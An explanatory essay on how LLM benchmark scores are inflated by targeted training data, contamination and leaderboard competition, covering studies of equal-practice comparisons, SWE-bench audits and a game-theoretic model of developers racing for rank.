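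A developer can also rewrite ordinary documents as questions and answers, as Stability AI did for StableLM 2. For Olmo 3, the team had a commercial model turn posts and comments from academic Reddit forums into multiple-choice questions. In a trial, half the training text came from these questions and half from ordinary web pages. The MMLU score was 58.8, compared with 55.6 for web pages alone, but the score on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K was lower, at 21.2 compared with 22.4.

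The team also generated questions about Wikipedia passages, following rules inspired by the instructions given to the writers of reading-comprehension benchmarks. Scores improved mainly on three such benchmarks. This practice has an obvious use, because people give chatbots documents and ask questions about them.

Synthetic exercises can resemble a test even more closely. The MATH benchmark comes with 7,500 training problems. For each one, the Olmo 3 team generated 100 similar problems, then wrote solutions in code and explanations in conversational English. *Olmo 3* openly describes the data as "targeted to improve performance on the MATH benchmark". In a trial, the data raised the MATH score by 13.2 points and the GSM8K score by 13.9, so the gains extended to a second mathematics test.

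The team generated an older set, reused from Olmo 2, to improve mathematics in general, but measured progress by the GSM8K score. The set raised GSM8K by 38.2 points and MATH by 10.4. The two gains aren't directly comparable, and MATH is much harder, but one would expect this pattern if measuring progress by GSM8K had narrowed the team's general aim.

The form of the data can matter more than whether it contains the test questions. When the team searched its midtraining data for leaked benchmarks, it found all of GSM8K. Yet a model trained on the unfiltered data scored slightly worse on GSM8K than one trained on the filtered data. The developers of Marin, another open model, had seen the same thing, and the team points to their explanation that the leaked copies were in a different format from the test. Leaks did inflate scores on some other benchmarks, including two of the reading-comprehension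 tests.

The format of training data can also ruin a score. In another trial, the training data included special markers between the turns of a chat, which the model had not seen in pretraining. The model put the markers in its answers, and the scoring program could not read these answers, so the GSM8K score fell from 49 to 0. This drop doesn't show that the model had become worse at arithmetic.

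### Practice environments for agents

Many of the most prominent benchmarks now test agents, which carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a command line. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the outcome, and training makes the behaviour that led to success more likely. Developers therefore need practice environments, each with a task, a working copy of some software and an automatic grader.

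SWE-bench takes its tasks from problems that people reported in real software projects on the website GitHub, and a program grades each solution by running the project's tests. According to *SETA* (2026), several later projects extended this design into large training collections. *Tev* (2026) describes how researchers first collected more GitHub problems with their tests, then began to make new ones, for example by planting bugs in working software or by writing a problem description to match an existing code change.

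Poolside started with about 236,000 code changes from public projects and kept between 30,000 and 60,000 as training tasks. It kept a change only if the project's tests failed without it and passed with it. Those tests then served as the grader in reinforcement learning. Poolside advertises its models' scores on three SWE-bench variants, whose tasks have much the same structure.

A team could arrive at this design without having SWE-bench in mind. Anyone who needs thousands of programming tasks that a computer can grade will probably turn to public projects that already have tests, as SWE-bench's creators did. Screening out copied tasks doesn't remove the resemblance. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* screened its tasks against three versions of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, but the tasks that remain still give practice in automatically graded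 command-line work.

Models get less practice at work that is hard to grade automatically. *Tev* points out that existing training tasks are mostly the size of a single code change or session, and that the test suite limits how complex a task can be. Programmers also have to clarify vague requests and write code that colleagues can maintain, but pass-or-fail tests barely measure these skills.

There is a stronger case that practice environments teach useful skills than that multiple-choice questions do. *Tmax* (2026) describes 13,565 environments for command-line agents. Training on them produced the best Terminal-Bench 2.0 score among open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and also improved results on SWE-bench Verified and on AIME, a school mathematics competition. *daVinci-Env* (2026) reports that practice in repairing software improved mathematics and science scores as well.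 Familiarity with the format of software tasks is unlikely to explain gains in competition mathematics. Poolside runs reinforcement learning inside the same agent software that it ships to customers, so the model practises under the conditions in which customers use it.

### Fifty-six models and equal practice

These reports show that developers fit their data to benchmarks, but each covers only one developer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to measure the total effect across the field. They studied 56 base models (models without post-training) with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared models from before and after November 2023, because developers began to report practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining around then.

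Newer models often had more computing power behind them, so a plain comparison of scores would have been unfair. The researchers estimated each model's pretraining compute as six times its parameters times its training tokens, and fitted this equation for accuracy *A*:

*A* = *r* + *α* · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *ε*

Here *r* is the score from random guessing and *C* is compute. Below a threshold *c*, models do no better than guessing. Above it, accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, at a rate *α*. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and *ε* is noise. The coefficient of interest, *θ*, is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same compute, which was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

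The researchers then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Older models improved greatly, some of them from the level of random guessing, while newer models gained little. The difference between the two groups fell close to zero and was no longer statistically significant on either benchmark. The newer models had probably already received most of this kind of training.

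To test that explanation, the researchers tried to reproduce the gap using only older models. They trained copies of these models on the task data and left the originals unchanged. The trained copies outscored the originals by slightly more than the newer models had outscored the older ones. When both groups then received further training on the task data, the difference disappeared again. In a related check, the researchers used a classifier to distinguish older models from newer ones by their compute and score. Its accuracy for GSM8K was 74%, but fell to 52.5%, barely better than chance, after the older models had been trained on 64,000 examples.

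The results were similar when the researchers moved the split to September 2023 or January 2024, and when they repeated the comparison with a separate set of 36 chat models. Among the base models, those trained on both English and Chinese text led the mainly English ones by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, but equal practice removed that gap too.

Giving every model the same practice also changed their ranking. On GSM8K, the 56 models moved 7.7 places on average, and one moved 21. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models had looked clearly better for their compute than Meta's Llama 2 and the Pythia research models, but after practice all three families scored about the same for a given amount of compute. By the researchers' measure, the gains developers had made since November 2023 in getting higher scores from the same compute were a sixth as large after practice as they had first appeared.

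### Question format or memorised answers

The newer models might have been trained on more leaked test questions. To test this, the researchers used ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Both benchmarks offer four answers per question. The usual scoring method checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without showing it a lettered list. Under this method, newer models had no significant advantage over older ones with the same compute.

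When the researchers then presented the same questions in MMLU's style, with lettered answers to choose from, a gap appeared that was about as large as the one on MMLU. Practice on MMLU-style questions removed it. They also scored MMLU without lettered options, and the newer models' advantage shrank and was no longer significant.

If newer models had memorised the answers to MMLU, they should have kept some advantage when the letters were removed. This doesn't completely rule out memorisation, which can be tied to a format, as the leaked GSM8K copies suggest. But for memorisation to explain the ARC and HellaSwag results, both benchmarks would need to have leaked in a lettered version that their standard scoring doesn't use, which seems unlikely. A better ability to handle lettered options explains all the results, and it means that part of the apparent growth in knowledge on MMLU was skill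 at taking multiple-choice tests.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

The same study is relevant to claims about emergent abilities, which are absent in small models and appear abruptly as models grow. Performance on MMLU was a standard example. Among the older models, scores stayed near random guessing until pretraining compute reached about 10²² arithmetic operations, then rose quickly. After practice on 64,000 multiple-choice questions, the rise began at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a seventeenth of the compute. A straight line relating scores to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation in scores before practice and 95% afterwards.

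Many of the smaller models evidently had some relevant knowledge but couldn't express it by choosing a letter. This weakens MMLU as evidence for sudden jumps in ability, although it doesn't rule out such jumps elsewhere. Forecasters who use small models to predict how large ones will perform would do better to give them all some practice with multiple-choice questions first.

### Limits of the causal claim

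Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models did better mainly because they had trained more on the test task. Nobody could observe this directly, so the conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that fine-tuning a finished model resembles the task training that developers mix into pretraining, which the reproduced gap supports. The second is that the benefit of task training levels off, so that models end up equally prepared even if some had more of it earlier. The researchers take older models catching up as some evidence for this.

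The estimates also do not rule out real progress. In their causal analysis, the researchers estimated that newer models had an advantage of 0.0 points on GSM8K after accounting for practice, but the standard error was 3.2, so an advantage of about 6 points would be compatible with the result. The MMLU estimate is much more precise, at −0.4 points with a standard error of 0.9.

Results on five harder benchmarks were more mixed. Newer models scored higher than older ones on all five, and equal practice narrowed every gap. The gap almost disappeared on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on MuSR. But it shrank by only 19% on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by 33% on the hardest MATH problems, and both remaining gaps were statistically significant. The practice may have been a poor match for MMLU Pro, because its questions offer ten answers and most of the practice questions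 offered four. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four answers, the remaining gap shrank and was no longer significant.

My-side explanations of this kind can be stretched too far, however, because one can always say that a stubborn gap needed better practice material.

Equal scores after practice also don't prove that the earlier difference was worthless. Working through 600,000 mathematics problems probably teaches a model some mathematics. If newer models had already learned it in pretraining, their higher GSM8K scores reflected a skill that users could benefit from without doing any fine-tuning themselves. The argument that practice taught only the format is much stronger for MMLU, where changing the format removed the gap.

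Holding training compute constant also hides the benefit of a smaller model. Llama 3 8B took about as much compute to train as Llama 2 70B and scored about the same, so the regression shows no progress between them, even though the newer model is nearly nine times smaller and far cheaper to run.

The study also includes no models newer than June 2024. Leading models have since come so close to the maximum on MMLU and GSM8K that neither benchmark separates them well. The 7 and 19 points therefore measure how far practice distorted comparisons in that period, and they can't be applied to the agents of 2026.

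### Later results on reasoning models

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, applied the idea to models fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning and also found a weakness in the earlier method. When they fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from different reasoning collections, its accuracy on MATH500, a selection of MATH problems, varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on the collection. Giving every model the same practice is therefore less neutral than it sounds, because the results can depend on which practice examples someone chooses.

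Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. The model first learns the format by reinforcement learning on that question. It then attempts the benchmark's other questions many times, and training rewards the answer it gives most often, whether or not that answer is correct. The model is therefore trained on the test questions, though without their answers. To check that the models weren't just adapting to those particular questions, Wang and Heckel trained on half of MATH500 and tested on the other half. Scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

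They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model from Alibaba, with versions that research groups had fine-tuned to reason better. In the published results, the fine-tuned versions led by an average of 27 points. After every model had gone through the new procedure, the lead nearly disappeared, and the base model beat several of them. Llama models showed a similar pattern.

One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the worked solutions of a much stronger model. It kept a consistent lead after equal preparation, so at least some post-training adds ability that this procedure can't supply. The experiments cover mostly small models and mathematics, and they don't show how much of the leading companies' recent progress would remain after equal preparation. Outsiders can't easily find out, because the procedure requires retraining each model, and the companies don't release the weights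 of their best ones.

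## Does a higher score still mean a better model?

Most people who read a leaderboard can't retrain the models on it, so they have to interpret the published scores. There is strong evidence that many scores are too high, patchier evidence that rankings are wrong, and very little evidence that the overall progress is an illusion. Sceptics often treat these three claims as one.

### Inflated scores, wrong rankings and unreal progress

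Suppose last year's best model scored 62 on a benchmark, and this year two companies announce Model X with 85 and Model Y with 82. Someone then writes new questions of the same kind and difficulty and tests all three models on them. The table gives three hypothetical outcomes.

| Model | Published score | New test, if scores are only inflated | New test, if the ranking is also wrong | New test, if there was no progress |
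| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last year's best | 62 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Model X | 85 | 78 | 74 | 56 |
| Model Y | 82 | 75 | 79 | 55 |

If preparation inflated every model's score by six or seven points, correcting for it would still leave X ahead of Y and 22 points ahead of last year's model. If preparation added 11 points to X's score and only 3 to Y's, X would wrongly rank above Y, but both would still be far better than last year's model. Inflation would have to be much larger, and almost all of it in the new models' scores, to account for the whole of the year's gain.

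Inflated scores can do harm by themselves, though. A hospital that accepts at most 20 wrong answers in 100 would buy X based on its published score, but X would give 22 wrong answers.

### Old tests with new questions

Researchers can check whether scores are inflated by making a second version of a test. Benjamin Recht and colleagues did this for ImageNet in 2019. They gathered new photographs, following the original method as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them without retraining. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed. A model that was one point better on the old test was, on average, slightly more than one point better on the new one. If years of competition had mostly fitted models to the old images, the later models should have lost part of their lead.

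Logan Engstrom and colleagues showed in 2020 that most of the fall in accuracy came from noise in the selection of the new photographs, which had made them harder. Only about 3.6 percentage points of the drop remained unexplained. A lower score on any rebuilt test can mean either that the old score was inflated or that the new questions are harder.

The best-known replication for language models is GSM1k, from 2024. The data company Scale AI had people write roughly 1,200 new school-mathematics problems to match GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and several model families did worse at nearly every size. Scores for leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic fell very little. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K questions also tended to drop further, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old test. Because GSM8K inflated some models'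 scores more than others, it could have ranked some models in the wrong order.

MathArena, a project that researchers at ETH Zurich began in 2025, tests models on mathematics competitions soon after the problems come out. The researchers found strong signs that models had been trained on the 2024 AIME problems, but the leading models also did well on harder contests held after those models were released.

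Testing a model on new questions of the same type can show whether it memorised the old ones, but not whether it practised that type of question. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of some MuSR puzzles, and the model also improved on MuSR puzzles it had not practised. A replication with fresh puzzles would therefore have found nothing wrong, although the model did no better on detective stories from another benchmark. That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because Olmo 3 did little better than guessing on the detective stories, which may simply have been too hard to show an improvement. Similarly, the newer models in the 56-model study lost most of their lead after all the models had equal practice, and memorised questions explained little of that lead.

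### How much contamination adds

The simplest way to estimate how much leaked questions raise a score is to leave them out. If a model answers 60% of a whole benchmark correctly, but only 50% of the questions that don't overlap with its training data, the leaks appear to have added 10 points. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) did this for 13 benchmarks and seven older models in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*. For the largest Llama 1 model, the estimated gain was 18 points on HumanEval, 25 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and at least 10 on three other benchmarks, including MMLU.

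Three benchmarks showed no significant effect. In two of these, up to about half the questions overlapped with the training data, so overlap alone doesn't establish that a score is too high. The Llama models generally gained more from a given amount of leaked material than the smaller Pythia models did. However, these are correlations. If the leaked questions were also the easy ones, the model would have done better on them anyway.

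Singh and colleagues think that many developers have underestimated contamination because their checks miss too much of it. A typical check looks for strings of words that a test question shares with the training data. A check that counts only long strings, or strings that appear several times, misses leaks that affect the score. One that adds up many short fragments flags questions that merely share stock phrases, such as "a mosaic with chips of". Measuring the longest shared passage worked best overall, detecting significant gains in 54 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 33 to 37 for the other methods.

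No check of this sort can find a reworded question. Spiesberger and colleagues found equivalents of test questions in Olmo 3's training data and ran them through the filters that developers had described for GPT-3, GPT-4, Olmo 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces equivalents. All the filters combined removed 0.57% of the MBPP equivalents.

They also tried to estimate how much such material raises scores when it appears in realistic amounts. In Olmo 3's data, about 4 training examples in 10,000 were equivalent to any given MBPP question. The researchers therefore took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 of them with rewritten MuSR puzzles, four for each of 125 originals. They compared the resulting model with one trained on clean data. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated version of Olmo 3 led by 11.4 points on the 125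 puzzles it had not been trained on. For two Qwen models, the leads were 9.9 and 11.4 points.

Ten points is a plausible size for the effect on a susceptible benchmark, but subtracting ten points from every score would be a mistake. Part of Olmo 3's gap came from the clean model getting worse late in training, when its accuracy fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. The amount of contamination was realistic for each puzzle, but all 125 puzzles had equivalents in the data at once, so one training example in twenty was a MuSR puzzle. On ZebraLogic, training on rewritten puzzles barely helped, and one way of rewriting them lowered the score by more than 8 points.

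### Correcting a contaminated score

A developer that can't keep every test question out of its data might at least estimate what the leaks added. Scoring only the clean questions is a crude way to do this, and it fails if the leaked questions were harder or easier than the rest. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers deliberately insert a few test questions, in known numbers of copies, and hold others back. The developer can then learn what a model's output looks like when it has memorised a question. The corrected score is

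(1/*n*) Σ [*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ + (1 − *p*ᵢ)*y*ᵢ]

Here *n* is the number of questions, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the model answered question *i* correctly and 0 if it didn't. The term *p*ᵢ is the estimated probability that the question leaked, and *q*ᵢ is the estimated probability that the model would have answered it correctly without the leak. Suppose a model correctly answers a question that has a 90% chance of having leaked, and that it would have had a 40% chance of answering correctly without the leak. The model then earns 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46 of a point for that question.

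Wei and colleagues tested this correction on two models trained identically, except that one had test questions in its training data, so they knew what the uncontaminated score should be. They simulated MMLU tests in which 30% of the questions had leaked. The uncorrected score was typically off by 1.8 points if each leaked question had appeared once in training, and by 13.1 points if it had appeared 64 or 256 times. The correction reduced the 13.1-point error to 1.8 points.

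The correction worked less well in other cases. When the model had seen each leaked question only once, the correction made the error slightly larger, because seeing a question once barely changes the model's output. When only easy questions had leaked, the uncorrected score was nearly right, and the correction introduced an error of 11.2 points. When only hard questions had leaked, it reduced the error from 29.2 points to 15.4, which is still far too large for ranking close competitors.

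Ten inserted examples were enough to calibrate the detector of memorised questions, so the method takes little effort. But it needs the developer's cooperation, and the simulation covers only exact copies. The method also isn't meant to remove the benefit of practising similar questions, which may by now be the larger part of the problem.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

For about 18 months, SWE-bench Verified was a standard score in announcements of new models. A program grades each solution with the software project's own tests, which the model doesn't see. The original SWE-bench contained many unfair tasks, so OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and published the 500 best in August 2024.

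The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4%).

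The most common fault was a test that required a detail missing from the task description. One task is to make a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution fails if the function has any other name. Another task describes only one of the three bugs in a mathematics library that its tests cover.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which were chosen because a strong model kept failing them, and unfair tasks should be concentrated in that group. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page documenting the research group's own runs of the benchmark, labels the benchmark "Flawed" but gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10% for the error rate. OpenAI's audit was more intensive, which may explain the difference.

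OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns on each task. All three reproduced some original fixes or exact wording from the task descriptions. Opus quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Because GPT-5 had the answers, another model checked the strongest cases to confirm that GPT-5 had not given too much away. OpenAI published examples but no count of affected tasks, so the exercise shows that the models had seen some of the benchmark, but not how much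 this raised their scores.

The two problems make each other worse. A model that fixes the diagram tool without having seen the original solution will probably fail, while one that remembers the name `get_annotation` can pass. On such tasks, the score depends more on exposure to the benchmark than on programming ability. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and argued that gains no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real programming. Its audit best supports this claim for scores above about 84%, because a model that fails all 82 faulty tasks can score at most 83.6%.

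Passing the benchmark's tests did not always mean that the work was useful, either. Brand and Denain, who reviewed the benchmark for Epoch AI, rated its contamination risk as high and noted that it consists mainly of simple bug fixes in well-known projects. The evaluation group METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review AI-written patches that had passed the automatic tests, and the maintainers would have rejected many of them. The review covered 95 of the 500 tasks, and a maintainer may reject a patch for stylistic reasons that matter little to a customer, but the result suggests that the tests also let poor work through.

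OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It found less contamination there, and no model could recite a complete fix. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of that benchmark too. An automated review with a final human check found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and engineers counted 249. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation.

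The best score on SWE-bench Pro had meanwhile reached 80.3%. A model that failed all 200 broken tasks could have scored at most 72.6%, so the leading model must have passed some of them. By the automated review's count, only 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks had tests weak enough to accept an incomplete fix, so the model must also have passed some tasks with hidden requirements or misleading instructions. It may have done so through skill at inferring what a project's maintainers would want, which is useful to a programmer, or through luck or memory, and the score can't be used to tell which.

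### Progress on problems without an answer key

Models may still be getting better at programming despite the faults in SWE-bench. The top score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That 57-point gain is more than twice the largest contamination effect that Singh and colleagues estimated for any benchmark. The comparison is rough because the models and tests differ, but contamination would have had to raise scores far more than in any of those cases to account for most of the rise.

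New benchmarks can also exaggerate progress because their creators often discard every task that a current model solves, so that the test looks hard at launch. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 describes an extreme case in which a model solves 70% of the candidate tasks and the creators keep only the 30% it failed, so it starts at 0%. If those failures were pure chance, an equally able model would score, on average, 70% on the remaining tasks. Real failures are partly systematic, so the jump would be smaller, but some of the rapid early rise in scores on a new test may come from this selection.

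Unsolved problems offer better evidence of progress because they have no known answers to leak. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 open mathematics problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the company withdrew three of them for errors within a day. A model may have found a crucial step in an old paper, as mathematicians also do. Practice at writing proofs surely helped too, but in this case people want the model to be good at what it practised.

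These results make it very hard to argue that benchmark fitting explains most of the recent progress. They are less informative about how much better a model is at anything else, and they don't help a customer choose between two companies' products.

Spiesberger and colleagues warn against reading their work as a debunking of benchmark gains. They describe the gains as confounded, meaning that real improvement and familiarity with the test both contribute. They also take seriously the objection that familiarity may be good enough. If developers train models on nearly every task that people commonly bring to them, users may not care whether the models could do those tasks without that training. This argument works for common tasks but is less reassuring for someone with an unusual one.

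### Close rivals on one saturated benchmark

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can hardly distinguish them. The evaluation company Vals AI stopped running SWE-bench Verified on new models for this reason. In Vals AI's final table, *SWE-bench Verified*, dated 1 September 2026, the top three models are Claude Opus 5 with 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro with 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 96.2%. Comparisons like this, between close rivals on one saturated test, are the least trustworthy.

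Chance alone could produce gaps of this size. On 500 tasks, a score of 97% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, which is more than the difference between first and second place.

The tasks that still separate the leaders are also a poor sample of programming work. Claude Opus 5's score of 97.0% means it failed 15 tasks. If Vals AI used the same tests that OpenAI audited, the model passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI had called extremely difficult or impossible. Once every strong model can do the fair tasks, the ranking depends increasingly on the unfair ones. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that a leaderboard should publish a second score on any cleaner subset of its tasks, which would at least let readers see whether a model still leads on that subset.

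Faulty grading can affect some models more than others. *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* (Heiner, 2026) describes a task in which an agent has to enter a telephone number and the grader accepts only one format. Claude Haiku, a small model, and the much stronger Claude Fable both scored 20%. According to Heiner, Fable entered the right number 80% of the time, but often in another format. Heiner works for Surge, which makes competing benchmarks, so the example is hardly a neutral choice, but the mechanism is plausible.

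Differences in how people run a test can be larger than the gaps between models. Scores on SWE-bench Verified improved significantly when Epoch AI upgraded the software that models use to work on the test and raised their token limits. Vals AI ran its three top-scoring models with the same agent software, which removes one source of unfairness. Developers' own announcements often don't keep even the agent software the same. Marie complains that companies publish coding scores with very little information about the prompts, tools and sampling behind them.

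A benchmark is more likely to rank two models correctly when the true gap between them is large. In a hypothetical example, preparation inflates each model's score by an amount that varies from model to model, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. If one model is truly 10 points better than another, the benchmark will put them in the wrong order about 1% of the time. If it is truly 1 point better, the order will be wrong about 41% of the time. Adding more questions of the same kind won't help, because each developer's preparation affects those questions too.

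A buyer can learn something from a large gap between models on a test where the top scores are still well below the maximum, especially if the gap reappears on new questions. But DeepSeek's lead over OpenAI in the Vals AI table is only 0.2 points, or one task.

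## Why does each developer keep optimising when all might prefer to stop?

When two models are one task apart, as DeepSeek's and OpenAI's were in the Vals AI table, a little preparation can reverse their order. If both developers prepare equally, the order stays the same and both have done extra work. It seems they would both do better by not preparing. Chen and colleagues use game theory to ask whether competing developers would ever hold back without outside help.

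### The contest for rank

Each developer in their game starts with a model of some latent capability, *θ*, the general ability that a score should measure but that nobody can observe directly. The developer then chooses how much benchmark-specific effort, *e*, to make, measured in fine-tuning steps. Capability and effort together determine the model's score, *v*(*θ*, *e*). As before, a developer's payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of its effort.

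The developers all choose at once. They know the rewards and one another's capabilities, while the people who run the leaderboard see only scores.

An outcome is a Nash equilibrium if no developer could do better by changing its own effort while the others keep theirs the same. Such an outcome is stable even when it is bad for everyone. Chen and colleagues consider only pure strategies, in which each developer chooses one level of effort rather than picking at random among several, and this restriction greatly affects the result.

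They make three main assumptions about scores. First, a more capable model scores higher than a weaker one given the same effort. Second, further effort never lowers a score, but each step adds no more than the last, and the score eventually levels off. Third, catching up gets no easier at higher scores. For example, if a weaker model needs 500 more steps than a stronger one to reach 86%, it needs at least 500 more to reach 88%. They also assume that each extra step costs at least as much as the one before.

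To check these assumptions, the researchers fine-tuned five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on nine benchmarks, using size as the measure of capability. The curves for Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, fitted the assumptions well. The assumptions largely held on the other eight benchmarks too, with a few anomalies. This check is fairly undemanding, since the five models come from one developer and probably had similar preparation. The assumption about catching up seems most likely to fail for models from different companies, because a weaker model might learn faster from practice.

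### When nobody has a reason to move

A stable outcome must rank the models by capability. Suppose instead that a weaker model has overtaken a stronger one. Under the assumption about catching up, the stronger model's developer could retake the place with no more effort than the weaker model's developer is using to hold it. If the place is worth that effort to one of them, it is worth it to the other, so one of them would want to change its effort and the outcome would not be stable.

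The developer in last place then gets the last-place reward whatever it does, so it makes no benchmark-specific effort. The developer above it is already ahead without any effort, so it makes none either. The same reasoning applies all the way up the ranking, so in a stable outcome no developer makes any.

It remains to ask whether developers who are making no effort would be content to leave things that way. Let *e*ᵣ be the least effort that would lift the model in place *r* above the model directly ahead of it. Nobody has a reason to move if, for every place below first,

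*c*(*e*ᵣ) ≥ *R*ᵣ₋₁ − *R*ᵣ

The game has a stable outcome in pure strategies only if overtaking the model one place above would cost each developer at least as much as the higher place would add to its reward. Jumping several places needs no separate check because, under these assumptions, it costs at least as much as the single overtakings combined.

Chen and colleagues state in their abstract that current benchmarks produce games with no Nash equilibrium. Their theorem supports this only where overtaking costs little compared with the reward, a condition the abstract omits, and they did not measure the rewards on any real leaderboard. The leading developers plausibly meet this condition, since the gaps between their models are small and the sums at stake are large, but the theorem can't establish that they do.

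Elsewhere they write that developers face constant incentives to overtake when rewards are "sufficiently flat", which contradicts the theorem. If first and second place brought the same reward, nobody would spend anything to move up. This looks like a slip, because they later explain, correctly, that the incentive weakens when rewards fall gently from place to place. A large difference in reward between neighbouring places sets off the race.

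### A race over 0.4 points

Suppose model A scores 82.0 and model B scores 81.6. Each step of preparation adds 0.1 points and costs 1 unit. First place is worth 60 units more than second, and ties go to A.

Four steps would only bring B level with A, so B's developer takes five and gains 60 units for 5. A's developer can then regain first place with one step, because a tie is enough for A. B's developer then needs a sixth step, and so on.

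| Stage | A's steps | B's steps | A's score | B's score | First place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No preparation | 0 | 0 | 82.0 | 81.6 | A |
| B overtakes | 0 | 5 | 82.0 | 82.1 | B |
| A answers | 1 | 5 | 82.1 | 82.1 | A, on the tie |
| B answers | 1 | 6 | 82.1 | 82.2 | B |
| B's last profitable move | 54 | 59 | 87.4 | 87.5 | B |
| A answers | 55 | 59 | 87.5 | 87.5 | A, on the tie |
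| B gives up | 55 | 0 | 87.5 | 81.6 | A |
| A relaxes | 0 | 0 | 82.0 | 81.6 | A |

B's developer gives up when it would need 60 steps to win 60 units. A's developer then drops the 55 steps it no longer needs. Both models are back where they started, and B's developer again has a reason to take five steps.

A's developer could keep B out by taking 55 steps at the start. But if B's developer then made no effort, A's developer would wish it had made none either. The same is true of any effort large enough to deter B, so the game has no stable outcome.

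The race would never start if first place were worth only 5 units more than second, or if A led by 5.9 points, because B's developer could not profit from overtaking A.

An equilibrium does exist if the developers may randomise. The example closely resembles an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid whether or not it wins. A's lead of 0.4 points acts as a head start worth 4 units. *Colonel Blotto Games with Favoritism* (2021) restates a known result for two bidders when one has a head start. If the prize is worth more than the head start, both bidders choose their bids at random. On average, the trailing bidder gains nothing and the leading bidder gains only the value of its head start.

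If effort can take any value, not just whole steps, A's developer can expect 4 units from the race, compared with 60 if neither developer prepares. On average, the two developers together spend 56 units competing for a prize of 60. B comes first 49.8% of the time, even though A is always the more capable model.

This weakens a result that Chen and colleagues present as good news, that if the competition settles, it will rank developers in the right order. The result holds for pure strategies, but when developers randomise their choices, the ranking of two close rivals can be little better than chance.

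The example also casts doubt on the idea that every developer would prefer to stop. A's developer would gain 56 units from a truce, but B's developer would gain nothing, because it breaks even on average in the race and would certainly come second without it. B's developer has no reason to agree unless A's developer offers something in return.

### Why crowded leaderboards are worst

The closer two models' scores are, the less extra training it takes to swap their ranks. Chen and colleagues estimate that 18 extra training steps of eight examples each, or 144 examples in total, could change the ranking for the Qwen2.5 models on Winogrande. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) put the price of generating one synthetic mathematics example at about 0.02 US cents. At that rate, the 144 examples would cost about three cents.

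The estimate of 18 steps comes from curves fitted to the results, and a later calculation in the same study gives 13.7 steps for one pair, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful. The estimate also describes the easiest case of overtaking among five models on one benchmark. On HellaSwag, no amount of further training let a smaller Qwen2.5 model catch a larger one, so nobody would have had a reason to try. Chen and colleagues respond that real competitors are closer in ability than models of such different sizes. That is probably true of the leading companies, but less so further down a leaderboard.

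Models' scores can bunch together near the bottom of the scale as well as near the top, as on saturated benchmarks such as MMLU. Chen and colleagues give the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions on which all models did poorly at first. A harder benchmark therefore relieves the pressure to optimise only once it spreads the models out. Longer rankings are also more likely to be unstable. A ranking of 30 models has 29 pairs of neighbours, and it is unstable if the lower model in just one pair can overtake the other with little effort.

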